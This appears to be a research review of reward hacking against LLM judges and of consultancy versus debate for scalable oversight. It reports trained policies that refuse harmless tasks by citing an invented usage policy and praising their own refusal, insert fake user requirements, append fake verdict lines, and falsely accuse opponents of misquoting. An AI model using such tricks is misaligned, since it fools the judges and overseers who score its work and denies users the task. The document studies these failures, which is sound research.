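Liu and colleagues trained policies that did far better on Arena-Hard by refusing to do what the user asked. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as a reference judge. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its marks, using about 164,000 examples. Some of these smaller judges gave a mark immediately. Others reasoned first, and these learned from the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its marks. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training policies, which started from three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and trained for up to 1,200 steps. Finally, the reference judge marked the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

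Training on non-reasoning judges led to the overoptimisation described earlier. Most policies trained this way ended with the maximum mark of 9 from their own judge but did not get high marks from the reference judge. Policies trained on reasoning judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters scored highly with both their own judge and the reference judge. When the reasoning judge had 1.7 billion parameters, the reference judge's marks for the policy eventually declined.

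Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from the policy that began as Llama-3.1-8B and was trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found the same strategy throughout. A developer who saw only the scores would have missed it and concluded that the reasoning judges worked.

One prompt asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to succeed. The policy replied that it could not write any text "per platform policy" and offered to help with research or study tips instead. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response and added a note that the response had correctly refused, given a clear reason and offered alternatives. Next, it invented a rule forbidding essays, texts of a specified length and questions about which habits to change. It filled the rest of the output by repeating that the request violated this rule.

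The reference judge treated the rule as real in its reasoning. It described the essay as disallowed, repeated the policy's points about the clear reason and the alternatives, found no adversarial content, and answered 9.

The judge's instructions already included a defence against this. Preliminary runs had produced manipulative answers, so Liu and colleagues marked where each answer began and ended and told the judge to give a very poor score to anything written to manipulate it. They later rewrote the instructions to target the refusal strategy specifically, but the strategy still worked.

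It also worked on Arena-Hard, where the judge was GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing prompts, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6 per cent against Gemini 2.0 Flash, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4). It scored only 39.1 per cent on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include programming and mathematics questions, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the baseline for the hard prompts was o3-mini.

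Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama-3.1-8B policy on a reasoning judge that compared two answers instead of grading one. This policy scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on the hard prompts, using a different trick. When a user asked for a short program to take screenshots from a video, the policy wrote one, then added its own version of the user's request, with added requirements for two exact headings and a particular last word. It then wrote an answer that met those requirements. GPT-4.1 treated the requirements as the user's and marked the competing answer down for ignoring them.

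### Why agreement with the reference judge did not predict the result

Before training policies, Liu and colleagues tested how closely each small judge agreed with the reference judge on a fixed set of 738 examples. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100 here so perfect agreement is 100.

| Training judge | Agreement | Reference judge's marks for the policies |
|---|---|---|
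| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell as reward rose |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell as reward rose |
| 8B, reasoning trained only by reinforcement | 86.0 | Fell as reward rose |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 85.9 | High to the end |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | High to the end |

Two judges with nearly equal test scores, 86.0 and 85.9, led to opposite results. The judge with the highest agreement was among those whose policies fooled only the judge they were trained against.

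This is partly because the test measured agreement on ordinary answers. Language models that had never trained against these judges wrote the examples, which came from the same collection as the judges' training data. Training against a judge moves a policy away from such answers. A test set assembled before that training probably contains few refusals that cite an invented rule, so how a judge scores those refusals hardly affects its agreement score.

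Lyu and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared two related judges on mathematics problems. The judges had balanced accuracies of 0.979 and 0.933 on ordinary answers. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one run, because the more accurate judge accepted more of the short, empty responses that the policies were writing.

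It is still unclear why some policies learned to fool the reference judge. Training their judges on the reference judge's reasoning seems to have been essential, since judges that learned to reason only through reinforcement led to ordinary reward hacking. Liu and colleagues suggest that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning may be critical to its effectiveness. A less favourable explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like the reference judge also learns its mistakes, so a policy that finds a flaw in the copy has often found one in the original. Both explanations fit the rising marks, but the refusals are better evidence for the second, because the reference judge was giving top marks to answers that did not do the task. GPT-4.1 made a similar mistake, so the flaw is not unique to gpt-oss-120b, but this doesn't settle whether human readers would make it too.

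*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures hacking by the growing gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family, but cautions that the stronger judge "is not ground truth". This measure could miss the refusals because both judges scored them highly.

Lyu and colleagues propose a product of rates, which is a better guide than agreement because it accounts for what the policy writes. But someone has to list the patterns before measuring them, and few people would have thought to list an invented usage policy.

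### Is the refusal strategy alien?

Every sentence in the refusal to write the 350-word essay is readable, but a person trying to impress a judge would probably write the essay, perhaps with some flattery. Refusing a harmless request looks certain to lose, particularly when the judge has been told to put the user's request first and to watch for manipulation. The refusal would therefore count as alien if "alien" meant any strategy that people would not expect to win.

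The definition used here depends on whether a reader can explain why the strategy succeeds, and the output offers a good explanation. It invents a rule that makes refusal the right response, then praises the refusal for following it. The judge's reasoning goes through the same steps. A first-time reader could guess that the judge had mistaken the invented rule for a real one, much as the solver in the mathematics game might fool a judge by impersonating it. The strategy is therefore surprising but recognisable as a trick.

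The trick also lets the policy earn a high mark without being able to do the task. A small model may lack the skill to write a good essay, but it can reuse a refusal and change only a few details to fit each prompt.

Some details are harder to explain. The output repeats its claims far more often than a person would think necessary, and the answers from training on pairwise comparisons contain dozens of lines announcing the end of the text, the file or the session. A reader might guess that these lines lead the judge to treat the answer as finished, but couldn't tell whether they raise the mark or are incidental text that GRPO reinforced because it appeared in winning answers. Deleting the lines and having the judge mark the answer again would help to settle this. If the mark dropped, the lines would be a part of the strategy that people could read but not explain, even though they understood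 the rest.

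## What consultancy rewards, and when arguing makes a strategy easier to follow

It seems plausible that consultancy would lead to strategies that people can follow more easily than those learned under direct scoring. A policy that a judge scores directly can earn full marks without doing the task, as the refusals did. A consultant has less room for this because it has to convince the judge of one particular answer, which normally takes reasons. But its reward measures only how well it convinces the judge, and most of what might keep its text legible comes from other rules of the game or from the model's earlier training.

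### One round of consultancy

A consultant assigned answer A reads the story of the pilot, thinks in private, and writes an argument that quotes a passage about the fuel gauge. The judge may ask why the pilot set out with so little fuel, and the consultant replies. After a few exchanges, the judge's confidence in A becomes the consultant's reward.

The rules of consultancy vary between studies. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used three rounds and limited the consultant to 300 words in each. In Michael and colleagues' study, the human judges decided when to stop and lost 0.05 points for every extra round. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gave the consultant two speeches and did not let the judge ask questions.

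A consultant receives a reward of 0.7 if the judge ends 70 per cent confident in its assigned answer, whether that answer is true or false. Because it cannot change its answer, it can only learn to argue differently. Under direct judging, a policy can sometimes raise its reward by reading the story more carefully and changing its answer from A to B.

Arnesen and colleagues compared two speeches for the same side of the same question and trained the model towards the one that left the judge more confident in that side's answer. Both speeches defend the same answer, so its truth cannot explain why one did better. The more persuasive speech may have used stronger evidence or a trick. When the assigned answer is false, making the judge more confident in it moves the judge further from the truth.

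### Variants of the game

Open consultancy, which Fabien Roger proposed in 2024, lets the consultant pick its side. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer it as a baseline because a consultant that must defend an answer it would reject may be artificially weak. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) provides some evidence that assigning a side matters in this way.

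A consultant that chooses which answer to argue for can earn reward by being right, provided that the judge notices when it is wrong. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues examined this in 2024 by keeping only the rounds in which a model's assigned answer matched the one it gave when asked directly. The judges tended to agree with the consultant whether or not it was right, so when it was wrong, they usually were too. Training on such verdicts would risk reinforcing the consultant's mistakes along with its correct answers.

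These judges had no particular reason to favour one answer at the start. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, judges began 91 per cent of debates with confidence between 45 and 55 per cent. *Confirmation bias* (2025) argues that researchers should also test judges who begin with a wrong belief and should consider open consultancy as the baseline. A consultant that can choose its side might learn to defend whatever such a judge already believes.

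Letting the judge ask questions has made little measurable difference. Khan and colleagues found identical accuracy in debates with and without a human judge's questions. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect in preliminary runs and dropped the questions. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues cut consultancy and debate from three rounds to one, which leaves little room for questions, accuracy did not change significantly.

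Arnesen and colleagues distinguish three forms of consultancy by how the judge combines arguments for the two answers. In *single consultancy*, the judge sees arguments for only one answer. In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge evaluates a separate consultancy for each answer and the experimenters average the results, which removes the judge's general tendency to agree. Suppose B is correct, and the judge is 75 per cent confident in A after hearing the consultant for A, but 85 per cent confident in B after hearing the consultant for B. Under single consultancy, the judge accepts both answers and is wrong once. The average confidence in B is (0.25 + 0.85)/2, or 55 per cent, so the ensemble correctly chooses B.

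In *double consultancy*, the judge reads both sets of speeches together and gives one verdict. Neither consultant sees what the other has written, so any advantage debate has over double consultancy should come from the debaters' replies to each other. Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant only to win at single consultancy, then tested it in single, ensembled and double consultancy. Its reward therefore never included the comparison that makes the last two more reliable.

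### The case for legible strategies

An argument gives reasons that a person can consider. If a consultant writes that the pilot turns back because the gauge has fallen to a quarter, a person can consider both the claim and the reason, whereas a bare "A" comes with no reasoning. However, a policy under direct judging can also give reasons, and a consultant's reasons may not be what convinces the judge. If an odd phrase beside the argument raises the judge's confidence, training reinforces the phrase. The instruction to argue makes ordinary arguments very common and gibberish very rare at the start of training, but strong optimisation can overcome this.

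Any pressure towards readable argument also applies only to the text the judge reads. Khan and colleagues gave their models a scratchpad that no other player could see, and Kenton, Siegel and their co-authors showed the judge only the finished argument. A consultant could privately note that the radio scene settles the question in favour of B, decide never to mention it, and then write a clear paragraph about fuel. Training reinforces whatever private reasoning preceded a successful argument, but a consultant gains nothing by making that reasoning readable. In the mathematics game of Kenton and Janzer's team, a player received −1 if its hidden reasoning broke a required format, but this rule restricted the layout of the reasoning and not its content.

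#### Quotations

Because software can check quotations, they give a better reason to expect strategies that people can understand. Khan and colleagues used a tool that searched the story for each quotation and marked it as verified if it matched exactly and unverified if it didn't. They told the judge to trust only verified quotations. They point out that without such a tool, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is correct. A person can understand a quotation and confirm that it is real, so people can at least partly check a strategy built on quotations.

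People who play the consultant rely on quotations. In Michael and colleagues' games with human players, consultants supplied 402 characters of new quotation per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters combined. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge has little reason to believe a consultant's unsupported claims, whereas a debater's claim becomes more credible if the opponent fails to refute it.

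Language models responded to the same rules differently from people. As a consultant, GPT-4 supplied only 169 characters per round, and 26 per cent of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 2 per cent for people. The protocol allows quotation but does not ensure it, and the consultants that Arnesen and colleagues trained came to quote less.

A true quotation can also mislead if the consultant leaves out the passage that answers the question. Michael and colleagues found that in 52 per cent of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. This was also the most common error in Khan and colleagues' consultancies. In such cases the judge can understand every sentence and verify every quotation, but can't tell from the text what is missing.

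#### Questions

A judge can ask about a gap it suspects. Michael and colleagues describe consultancies in which careful questioning drew out the right evidence, so questions can help a skilled judge. But the consultant chooses how to reply, and the judge has to guess what to ask about a story it has not read.

Human consultancy was slow as well as unreliable. Consultancies lasted 4.0 rounds on average, compared with 2.7 for human debates. A judge's score was log₂ of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus a penalty for extra rounds. A judge who stopped immediately with 50 per cent confidence in each answer would have scored −1. Judges averaged −1.24 in human consultancy and −0.89 in human debate.

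The judge in Arnesen and colleagues' game never asks questions, so the consultant faces no pressure from them. In a game with questions, training would favour the replies that satisfy the particular judge used. If that judge accepted a confident restatement as an answer, training would not push the consultant to give a better one.

#### Human transcripts

Some consultants learn to argue by imitating people before they receive any reward. Arnesen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama3-8B on transcripts of human debaters from Michael and colleagues and GPT-4 debaters from Khan and colleagues. The model therefore started reward training already writing claims, quotations and rebuttals in ordinary English, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model helped to preserve them. This is probably one of the strongest reasons to expect readable text, but it has little to do with consultancy,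 because a developer could also start a directly judged policy from well-written human answers.

The choice of judge also matters, because training favours what this judge accepts, and that may differ from what people understand. Arnesen and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo judge initially agreed with the consultant 72 per cent of the time, although the consultant was right only half of the time. Fine-tuning the judge on human verdicts from the two earlier studies made it more accurate and better calibrated. A consultant that convinces the fine-tuned judge is more likely to convince people too, at least with text like that in the earlier transcripts. When the policy writes something new, there are no human verdicts to guide the judge. People can also be convinced by a false argument that they understand. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40 per cent of the time.

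### A trick and a piece of evidence

Suppose a consultant receives 1 when the judge accepts its answer and 0 when the judge rejects it, whether or not the answer is correct. The consultant defends correct and wrong answers equally often, and the judge accepts 70 per cent of the correct ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. The consultant's win rate is then (70 + 40)/2, or 55 per cent. The judge is right when it accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one, so its accuracy is (70 + 60)/2, or 65 per cent.

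| What the consultant learns | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Win rate | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 70% | 40% | 55% | 65% |
| A trick that works for any answer | 85% | 55% | 70% | 65% |
| Evidence that exists only for correct answers | 85% | 40% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| A deception that works only for wrong answers | 70% | 55% | 62.5% | 57.5% |

The trick raises the consultant's reward by 15 points but does not make the judge more accurate. The evidence makes the judge more accurate but raises the reward by only half as much, because it is useful in half of the rounds. A deception that works only for wrong answers raises the reward by the same amount as the evidence and makes the judge less accurate.

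If *a* is the acceptance rate for correct answers and *b* the rate for wrong ones, then

win rate = (*a* + *b*)/2

accuracy = 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2

The reward depends on the sum of the two rates and accuracy depends on their difference, so accuracy can rise or fall when the reward rises. Once the win rate passes one half, however, accuracy can be at most 1.5 minus the win rate, because *a* cannot exceed 1. The judge can be at most 80 per cent accurate at a win rate of 70 per cent, at most 60 per cent accurate at 90 per cent, and is at chance if the consultant always wins.

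Khan and colleagues observed this kind of decline when they made consultants more persuasive with best-of-*n* sampling and by having a model criticise and revise their arguments. Judges' accuracy fell as the consultants' win rate rose, and consultants defending wrong answers gained more from the selection than those defending correct ones. Their explanation is that models trained to be helpful and honest start out poor at defending falsehoods, so they have more room to improve. Michael and colleagues had seen the same weakness in GPT-4, whose judges were right 87 per cent of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74 per cent when it defended the correct one.

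Under direct judging, a policy chooses its own answer, so it can honestly earn more reward by being right more often. A consultant with an assigned answer can't do this, but it can still learn the trick. With the original acceptance rates, a policy that chooses its own answer and is right half of the time also wins 55 per cent of the time. If it learned to be right every time, it would win 70 per cent, the same as a consultant that has learned the trick. The trick therefore raises this policy's win rate as much as going from half right to always right, and a small change in style may be much easier to learn.

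None of this depends on whether people can understand the trick. The reward treats a confident tone and a meaningless phrase alike.

Elasky and colleagues found a real counterpart to the trick without any training. Their judges saw a programming problem or a grid puzzle, along with a stronger model's proposed answer, either alone or with that model's defence of it. The researchers report that consultancy "raises agreement with the proposer indiscriminately". On the puzzles, the defence helped judges recognise correct answers but also led them to endorse more wrong ones.

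A judge could resist a persuasive tone by ignoring everything except specific checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. Its protocol accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a bounded chance of passing a false claim. A persuasive tone would then help only if it helped a claim pass a check. Training a consultant under this rule would more strongly reward claims that someone can check, but it still wouldn't reward volunteering evidence against the consultant's answer.

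### Why tricks tend to cancel in debate

In a debate, the judge compares two texts. Khan and colleagues describe debaters' skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess, and the same formula can describe a single debate. If the text for the correct answer is *D* points more persuasive than the text for the wrong one, the judge chooses correctly with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Suppose *D* is 108, which makes the judge right 65 per cent of the time, and a debater discovers a trick worth 100 points to whoever uses it. If only the wrong side uses it, *D* falls to 8 and the judge's accuracy to 51 per cent. If both sides use it, their gains cancel, so *D* returns to 108 and accuracy to 65 per cent. The wrong side cannot offset evidence that only the correct side can use. If that evidence is worth 61 points, *D* rises from 108 to 169 and accuracy to about 72.5 per cent.

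When one model plays both sides, it starts using a new trick on both at about the same time, so neither side keeps the advantage for long. The same is true of ensembled consultancy. In the earlier example, a trick that raised the judge's confidence by 10 points in each consultancy would leave the average for B at 55 per cent. Comparing the two sides therefore cancels the trick, and neither side needs to refute the other.

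But cancellation protects the verdict without making the transcript easier to understand. When both debaters use the trick, the wrong side wins 35 per cent of the time, but it would win only 23 per cent if it alone gave the trick up. The correct side would also win less often if it gave the trick up, so both keep using it. A symmetric debate could therefore produce accurate verdicts from transcripts full of phrases that nobody can explain.

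To remove the trick, one debater has to stop it from earning reward, for instance by telling the judge that the remark about the ship's colour has no bearing on the question. The debater can object only if it recognises the trick, and the judge must then act on the objection. Elasky and colleagues found that some judges did not. When gpt-oss-20B judged gpt-oss-120B, it checked the answer itself in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in 16 to 31 per cent when a critic took part. With a critic, the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. Debate brought no significant improvement in that pairing.

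The calculation assumes the trick is equally useful to both sides. In early runs of the mathematics game, where the players have different jobs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for length. The calculation also assumes the trick leaves the evidence intact. If both debaters fill their speeches with text that distracts the judge, the correct side's advantage may shrink, and accuracy would fall towards one half.

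A biased judge can favour one answer no matter how skilled the debaters are. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, sketches an analysis in which debaters steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. A debater with the wrong answer would gain most from moving the discussion to a point the judge reliably gets wrong, and its opponent may have no equivalent move. Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. They help when jurors make different errors, but can amplify an error the jurors share.

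### Comparisons of judges' accuracy

Early experiments compared the two protocols by how often the judge reached the correct answer. The participants were people or models that had not been trained for the game with reinforcement learning.

| Study | Who argued | Who judged | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
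| Khan and colleagues | Language models | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Language models | 54% | 76% |

All four comparisons used stories that the judge could not read. Kenton, Siegel and their co-authors extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, and found debate more accurate than assigned consultancy on all of them. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. They warn that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time.

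The comparison by Elasky and colleagues avoids that weakness by using open consultancy. Debate helped the judge tell correct answers from wrong ones in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In those three pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges endorsed was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than under consultancy, and judges rejected correct answers about as often. A single critique produced almost all the benefit.

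These results support the view that one-sided argument makes a judge too ready to agree. They are only indirect evidence about legibility, because a judge can be right for reasons a reader cannot see, or wrong about a text any reader could follow.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have directly tested the hypothesis that consultancy makes strategies easier to follow. A direct test would train one policy by consultancy and another by direct judging, then measure how well people could follow what each had learned. Arnesen and colleagues compared trained consultants with trained debaters. Kenton and Janzer's team compared a directly judged solver with one that faced a critic, but had no consultant with an assigned answer. Voudouris's 2026 talk concerns debate and juries, and *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, discusses the supervision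 of AI systems more generally.

Such a test would need the same starting model, judge and questions for both policies, and both would have to write arguments of similar length. Otherwise, a difference in legibility might come from the human transcripts or the word limit. It would also need to compare the policies at the same distance from the starting model, because a consultant that had learned less would probably look more human. Readers could then try to predict which passages raised the judge's confidence, and the experimenters could check the predictions by deleting those passages. If readers predicted the effects better for the consultant than for the directly judged policy, that would be evidence for the hypothesis. Asking them only whether the text was clear would not be enough, because a text can be easy to read even when its effect on the judge can't be explained.

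## A reading game: what consultants and debaters learned

In the closest published experiment to that missing comparison, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained one small model, with 8 billion parameters, both as a consultant and as a debater, using the same judge and the same stories. Their results show how a model's writing changes when it argues alone and when the judge also reads an opponent. They cannot show whether consultancy makes text easier to follow than direct scoring does, because the experiment had no directly judged policy. The result is also early, and the judge was far more capable than the policies, the reverse of Kenton and colleagues' arrangement.

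### Stories, players and judge

The questions came from the harder part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. One side defended the correct answer, and the other defended the wrong answer that annotators had marked as the best distractor. As in the earlier reading games, only the players could read the story, and a program checked their quotations. The stories often ran to more than 10,000 tokens. Each player spoke twice. Debaters wrote their opening speeches without seeing each other's, then their second speeches at the same time, so nobody could reply to a second speech.

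The policies started as a version of Llama-3-8B that could read long texts. Each policy was first trained to imitate roughly 2,500 speeches. People wrote about a fifth of these and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the rest, so the policies' starting style came more from a language model than from human debaters.

Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned the judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, to correct two faults. Its stated confidence did not reliably reflect how often it was right, which matters when confidence is the reward. It also sided with consultants 72 per cent of the time, which would have capped its accuracy at 78 per cent, by the formula in the previous section, and made consultancy a weak baseline for debate. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* makes this criticism of an earlier study, whose judge believed consultants about 90 per cent of the time.

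The human verdicts used for the fine-tuning covered 851 debates and 760 consultancies, and about a tenth of them were wrong. The researchers then measured the judge's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the players' names, which were better calibrated than the percentages it wrote out.

This training also removed some of the judge's known weaknesses. *NYU Debate Training Update* (samarnesen, 2024), a preliminary report on the project posted under Arnesen's username, describes adding two tricks to speeches for the wrong answer. One restated the question and declared the wrong answer correct at the start and end of the speech. The other ended the speech with a line in the format of the judge's own verdict, naming that speaker as the winner. Each trick raised the original judge's error rate by 10 percentage points and had no effect on the fine-tuned judge. A person would recognise both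 tricks, and the researchers had thought of them in advance, but policies trained against the judge could still find others.

### Training on pairs of speeches

Arnesen and colleagues used a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy on pairs of texts without a separate reward model. To get the pairs, they chose one side of a debate as the target and had the policy write two alternative opening speeches for it. They paired each with the same opening speech from the opponent. The policy then wrote two alternative second speeches for the target after each pair of openings, which produced four complete transcripts for the judge.

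Suppose the judge's confidence in the target's answer is 0.8 and 0.6 in the two transcripts that begin with the first opening, and 0.5 and 0.7 in the two that begin with the second. Each second speech appears in only one transcript, so its reward is the judge's confidence for that transcript. Each opening's reward is the average over the two transcripts that contain it, which is 0.7 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The tree therefore yields three pairs to learn from, one of openings and two of second speeches.

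The policy then minimises the loss

*L* = *H*(*P*, *P*_θ) + α π_θ(*y*_w)

where

*P* = σ(γ*r*(*y*₀) − γ*r*(*y*₁))

*P*_θ = σ(β[log(π_θ(*y*₀)/π_ref(*y*₀)) − log(π_θ(*y*₁)/π_ref(*y*₁))])

Here *y*₀ and *y*₁ are the two speeches and *r* is the reward. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. The target *P* is how strongly the policy should prefer *y*₀, and γ sets how much a gap in the judge's confidence affects *P*. With γ = 7, the value for debate, the openings that earned 0.7 and 0.6 give a target of σ(0.7), or about 0.67. Ordinary DPO would set the target to 1 because it uses only the ranking of the two speeches.

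*P*_θ is the policy's current preference. It compares how much training has raised the probability of each speech relative to the starting model, π_ref. The cross-entropy *H* is smallest when *P*_θ equals *P*. The small last term, with α = 0.005, is meant to make the better speech *y*_w more probable. Because training minimises the loss, the plus sign as printed would have the opposite effect. The term therefore presumably stands for a quantity that falls as that probability rises.

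If the policy matched the targets exactly and the last term were negligible, the two formulas would give

π_θ(*y*₀)/π_θ(*y*₁) = π_ref(*y*₀)/π_ref(*y*₁) × exp((*r*(*y*₀) − *r*(*y*₁)) × γ/β)

This is the penalised optimum from earlier, with *b* = β/γ. Arnesen and colleagues set β to 0.5 for both games but, after a brief search for good settings, used γ = 7 for debate and γ = 10 for consultancy, so *b* is about 0.07 for debaters and 0.05 for consultants. If one speech gains 0.1 more confidence than another, its probability relative to the other would rise by a factor of about 4 in debate and about 7 in consultancy. The consultants therefore trained under a somewhat weaker penalty, and having an opponent may not explain every difference between the two policies.

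The search for strategies was short, with two rounds of training that each added 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. The judge therefore assessed about 30,000 speeches by each policy. A kind of text the starting model wrote once in a million speeches would have had about a 3 per cent chance of appearing at all. The experiment could reveal strategies close to the model's existing habits, but it was a weak test for rare, unreadable ones.

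### Where the judge's accuracy came from

Both policies won more often with training. The debater's win rate against other checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different points in training) rose from 31 to 67 per cent, and the final version beat the version from before preference training in 82.5 per cent of debates. The consultant convinced the judge 36 per cent of the time at first and about half the time at the end (the paper gives both 50 and 52 per cent).

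The judge's accuracy depended on the protocol. Arnesen and colleagues tested the judge on 433 questions. They called a question easy if the debater, before preference training, chose to defend the correct answer, which it did 66 per cent of the time.

| Protocol | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
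| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

These figures are averages over all the checkpoints. Debate is 9 points ahead of single consultancy, and 7 of those points require no contact between the two sides. Reading a case for each answer, as in ensembled consultancy, adds 4 points, and reading the two cases together adds another 3.

The judge was equally accurate when debates ended after the opening speeches, before any rebuttal, so rebuttal probably doesn't explain the remaining 2 points. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that rebuttal did little to change the verdicts, even though some second speeches look like rebuttals. Either the debaters rebutted badly or the judge didn't use their rebuttals.

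The one-speech version also compares the two kinds of training more cleanly, because debate and double consultancy are then the same game for the judge, and the policies differ only in whether they trained with an opposing speech beside their own. Before preference training, the judge was equally accurate with both. From the halfway point onwards, it was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, although the difference from the final consultancy checkpoint was not statistically significant. Competing for the verdict seems to have taught debaters to write speeches that helped the judge more, even without any exchange. samarnesen had earlier found no difference between the two protocols with one speech each, but only one of the four models in that test had gone through preference training, so the test had little chance of detecting an effect.

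The trend over training favours debate more clearly. The judge was 4 points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the version from before preference training, a difference very unlikely to be chance (*p* < 10⁻⁶), even though the debater was not trained to make the judge accurate and the judge was not trained on the debater's speeches. Accuracy under consultancy showed no clear trend, but the consultant's win rate moved over a narrower range than the debater's, which would make a weak trend harder to detect.

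In the earlier table, flat accuracy with a rising win rate is the expected result of a trick that works for any answer. If accuracy under single consultancy stayed at 68 per cent while the win rate rose from 36 to 50 per cent, the judge would have accepted 54 per cent of correct answers and 18 per cent of wrong ones at the start, and 68 and 32 per cent at the end. On these figures, the consultant's answers became 14 points more likely to be accepted, whether or not they were true.

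The strategy behind this may be harmless. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that the judge distrusted the early consultant partly because its speeches differed from those the judge had seen in fine-tuning, which came from people and GPT-4 Turbo. Some of the gain may have come from removing whatever caused that distrust.

### The consultant's speeches

The consultant's use of quotations fell by 70 per cent during preference training, but results varied so much that the drop was barely statistically significant. More strikingly, 98 per cent of the quoted material in the final consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first.

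The published transcripts cover two randomly chosen questions. On both, the fully trained consultant repeated its first speech almost word for word, despite instructions to offer new material. Before preference training, the same model's second speeches repeated some points but also added new passages from the story.

One of these questions asks why a character named Skkiru thinks an official, Bbulas, rigged a lottery. The consultant defends the answer that Bbulas was jealous over Skkiru's girlfriend. Its one useful quotation is "You've had your eye on her for some time," which Skkiru evidently says to Bbulas. The consultant uses the line three times in each speech, attributing it first to Bbulas and then to the girlfriend. The program marked the quotation as genuine every time because it checks only the words, not who said them. A careful reader could still notice that the line makes no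 sense as something Bbulas says about himself.

These speeches are readable and their repetition is easy to spot, but it is harder to explain why they won more often. Arnesen and colleagues had told the judge to trust only verified quotations from a consultant, and to treat missing evidence as a sign that the answer was wrong. Under those instructions, a consultant that quotes less should lose more often.

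The transcripts suggest some ordinary explanations. The earlier consultant often quoted badly. For a story about a war in space, it supported a claim about a character's wish for peace with a line about him laughing for ten minutes, and on the other question the program marked one of its quotations as invalid. Dropping poor evidence could make a speech more convincing. The count may also exaggerate the change if the researchers counted only quotations with a verification mark. For the war story, the trained consultant put its quotations in ordinary quotation marks and labelled them "Quote 1" and "Quote 2", so they had no such mark.

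Repetition may not have helped the consultant at all. Its first speech was in its prompt when it wrote the second, and copying is easy for a language model. If the second speech had little effect on the judge, training would not have discouraged the copying. Comparing the judge's confidence after one speech with its confidence after both would show whether the repetition helps. Until someone does this, the repetition could be either a strategy learned because it persuades the judge or a habit that training neither rewarded nor penalized.

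### The debater's speeches

The final debater quoted 96 per cent more words than it had before preference training. This is the experiment's best evidence that training a model to debate leads it to produce text that people can check. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weaker when the judge can compare it with a speech that cites evidence, so bluffing brings less reward in debate than in consultancy.

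But quoting more does not always add evidence. In one published debate, the question is whether a man wanted his girlfriend to live with him for a while or marry him forever. The trained debater arguing for marriage ends both of its speeches with a long passage in which the man kicks a broken lift door and telephones to complain. The passage is genuine but has almost no bearing on the question. If a judge trusts quotations, a model can gain by quoting more text, whether or not it is relevant. samarnesen tried to measure how relevant the earlier models' quotations were by giving GPT-4 only the quotations and asking which answer they supported. GPT-4 was right 59 to 72 per cent of the time, and preference training improved this only slightly.

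The other debater in that exchange used a stranger tactic. In its opening speech, before it had seen anything from its opponent, it quoted two genuine passages and added after each that the opponent's quotation was "not found in the text". The program had marked both passages as genuine, so a reader can see that the accusation is false. In another debate, a trained debater repeatedly claimed in its second speech to have provided direct quotations. That speech contained none, although its first speech had included some. The repeated claim resembles the self-praise that rubric-based judges reward. People can recognise both tactics, but the published transcripts stop before the verdict, so it is unclear whether either one helped.

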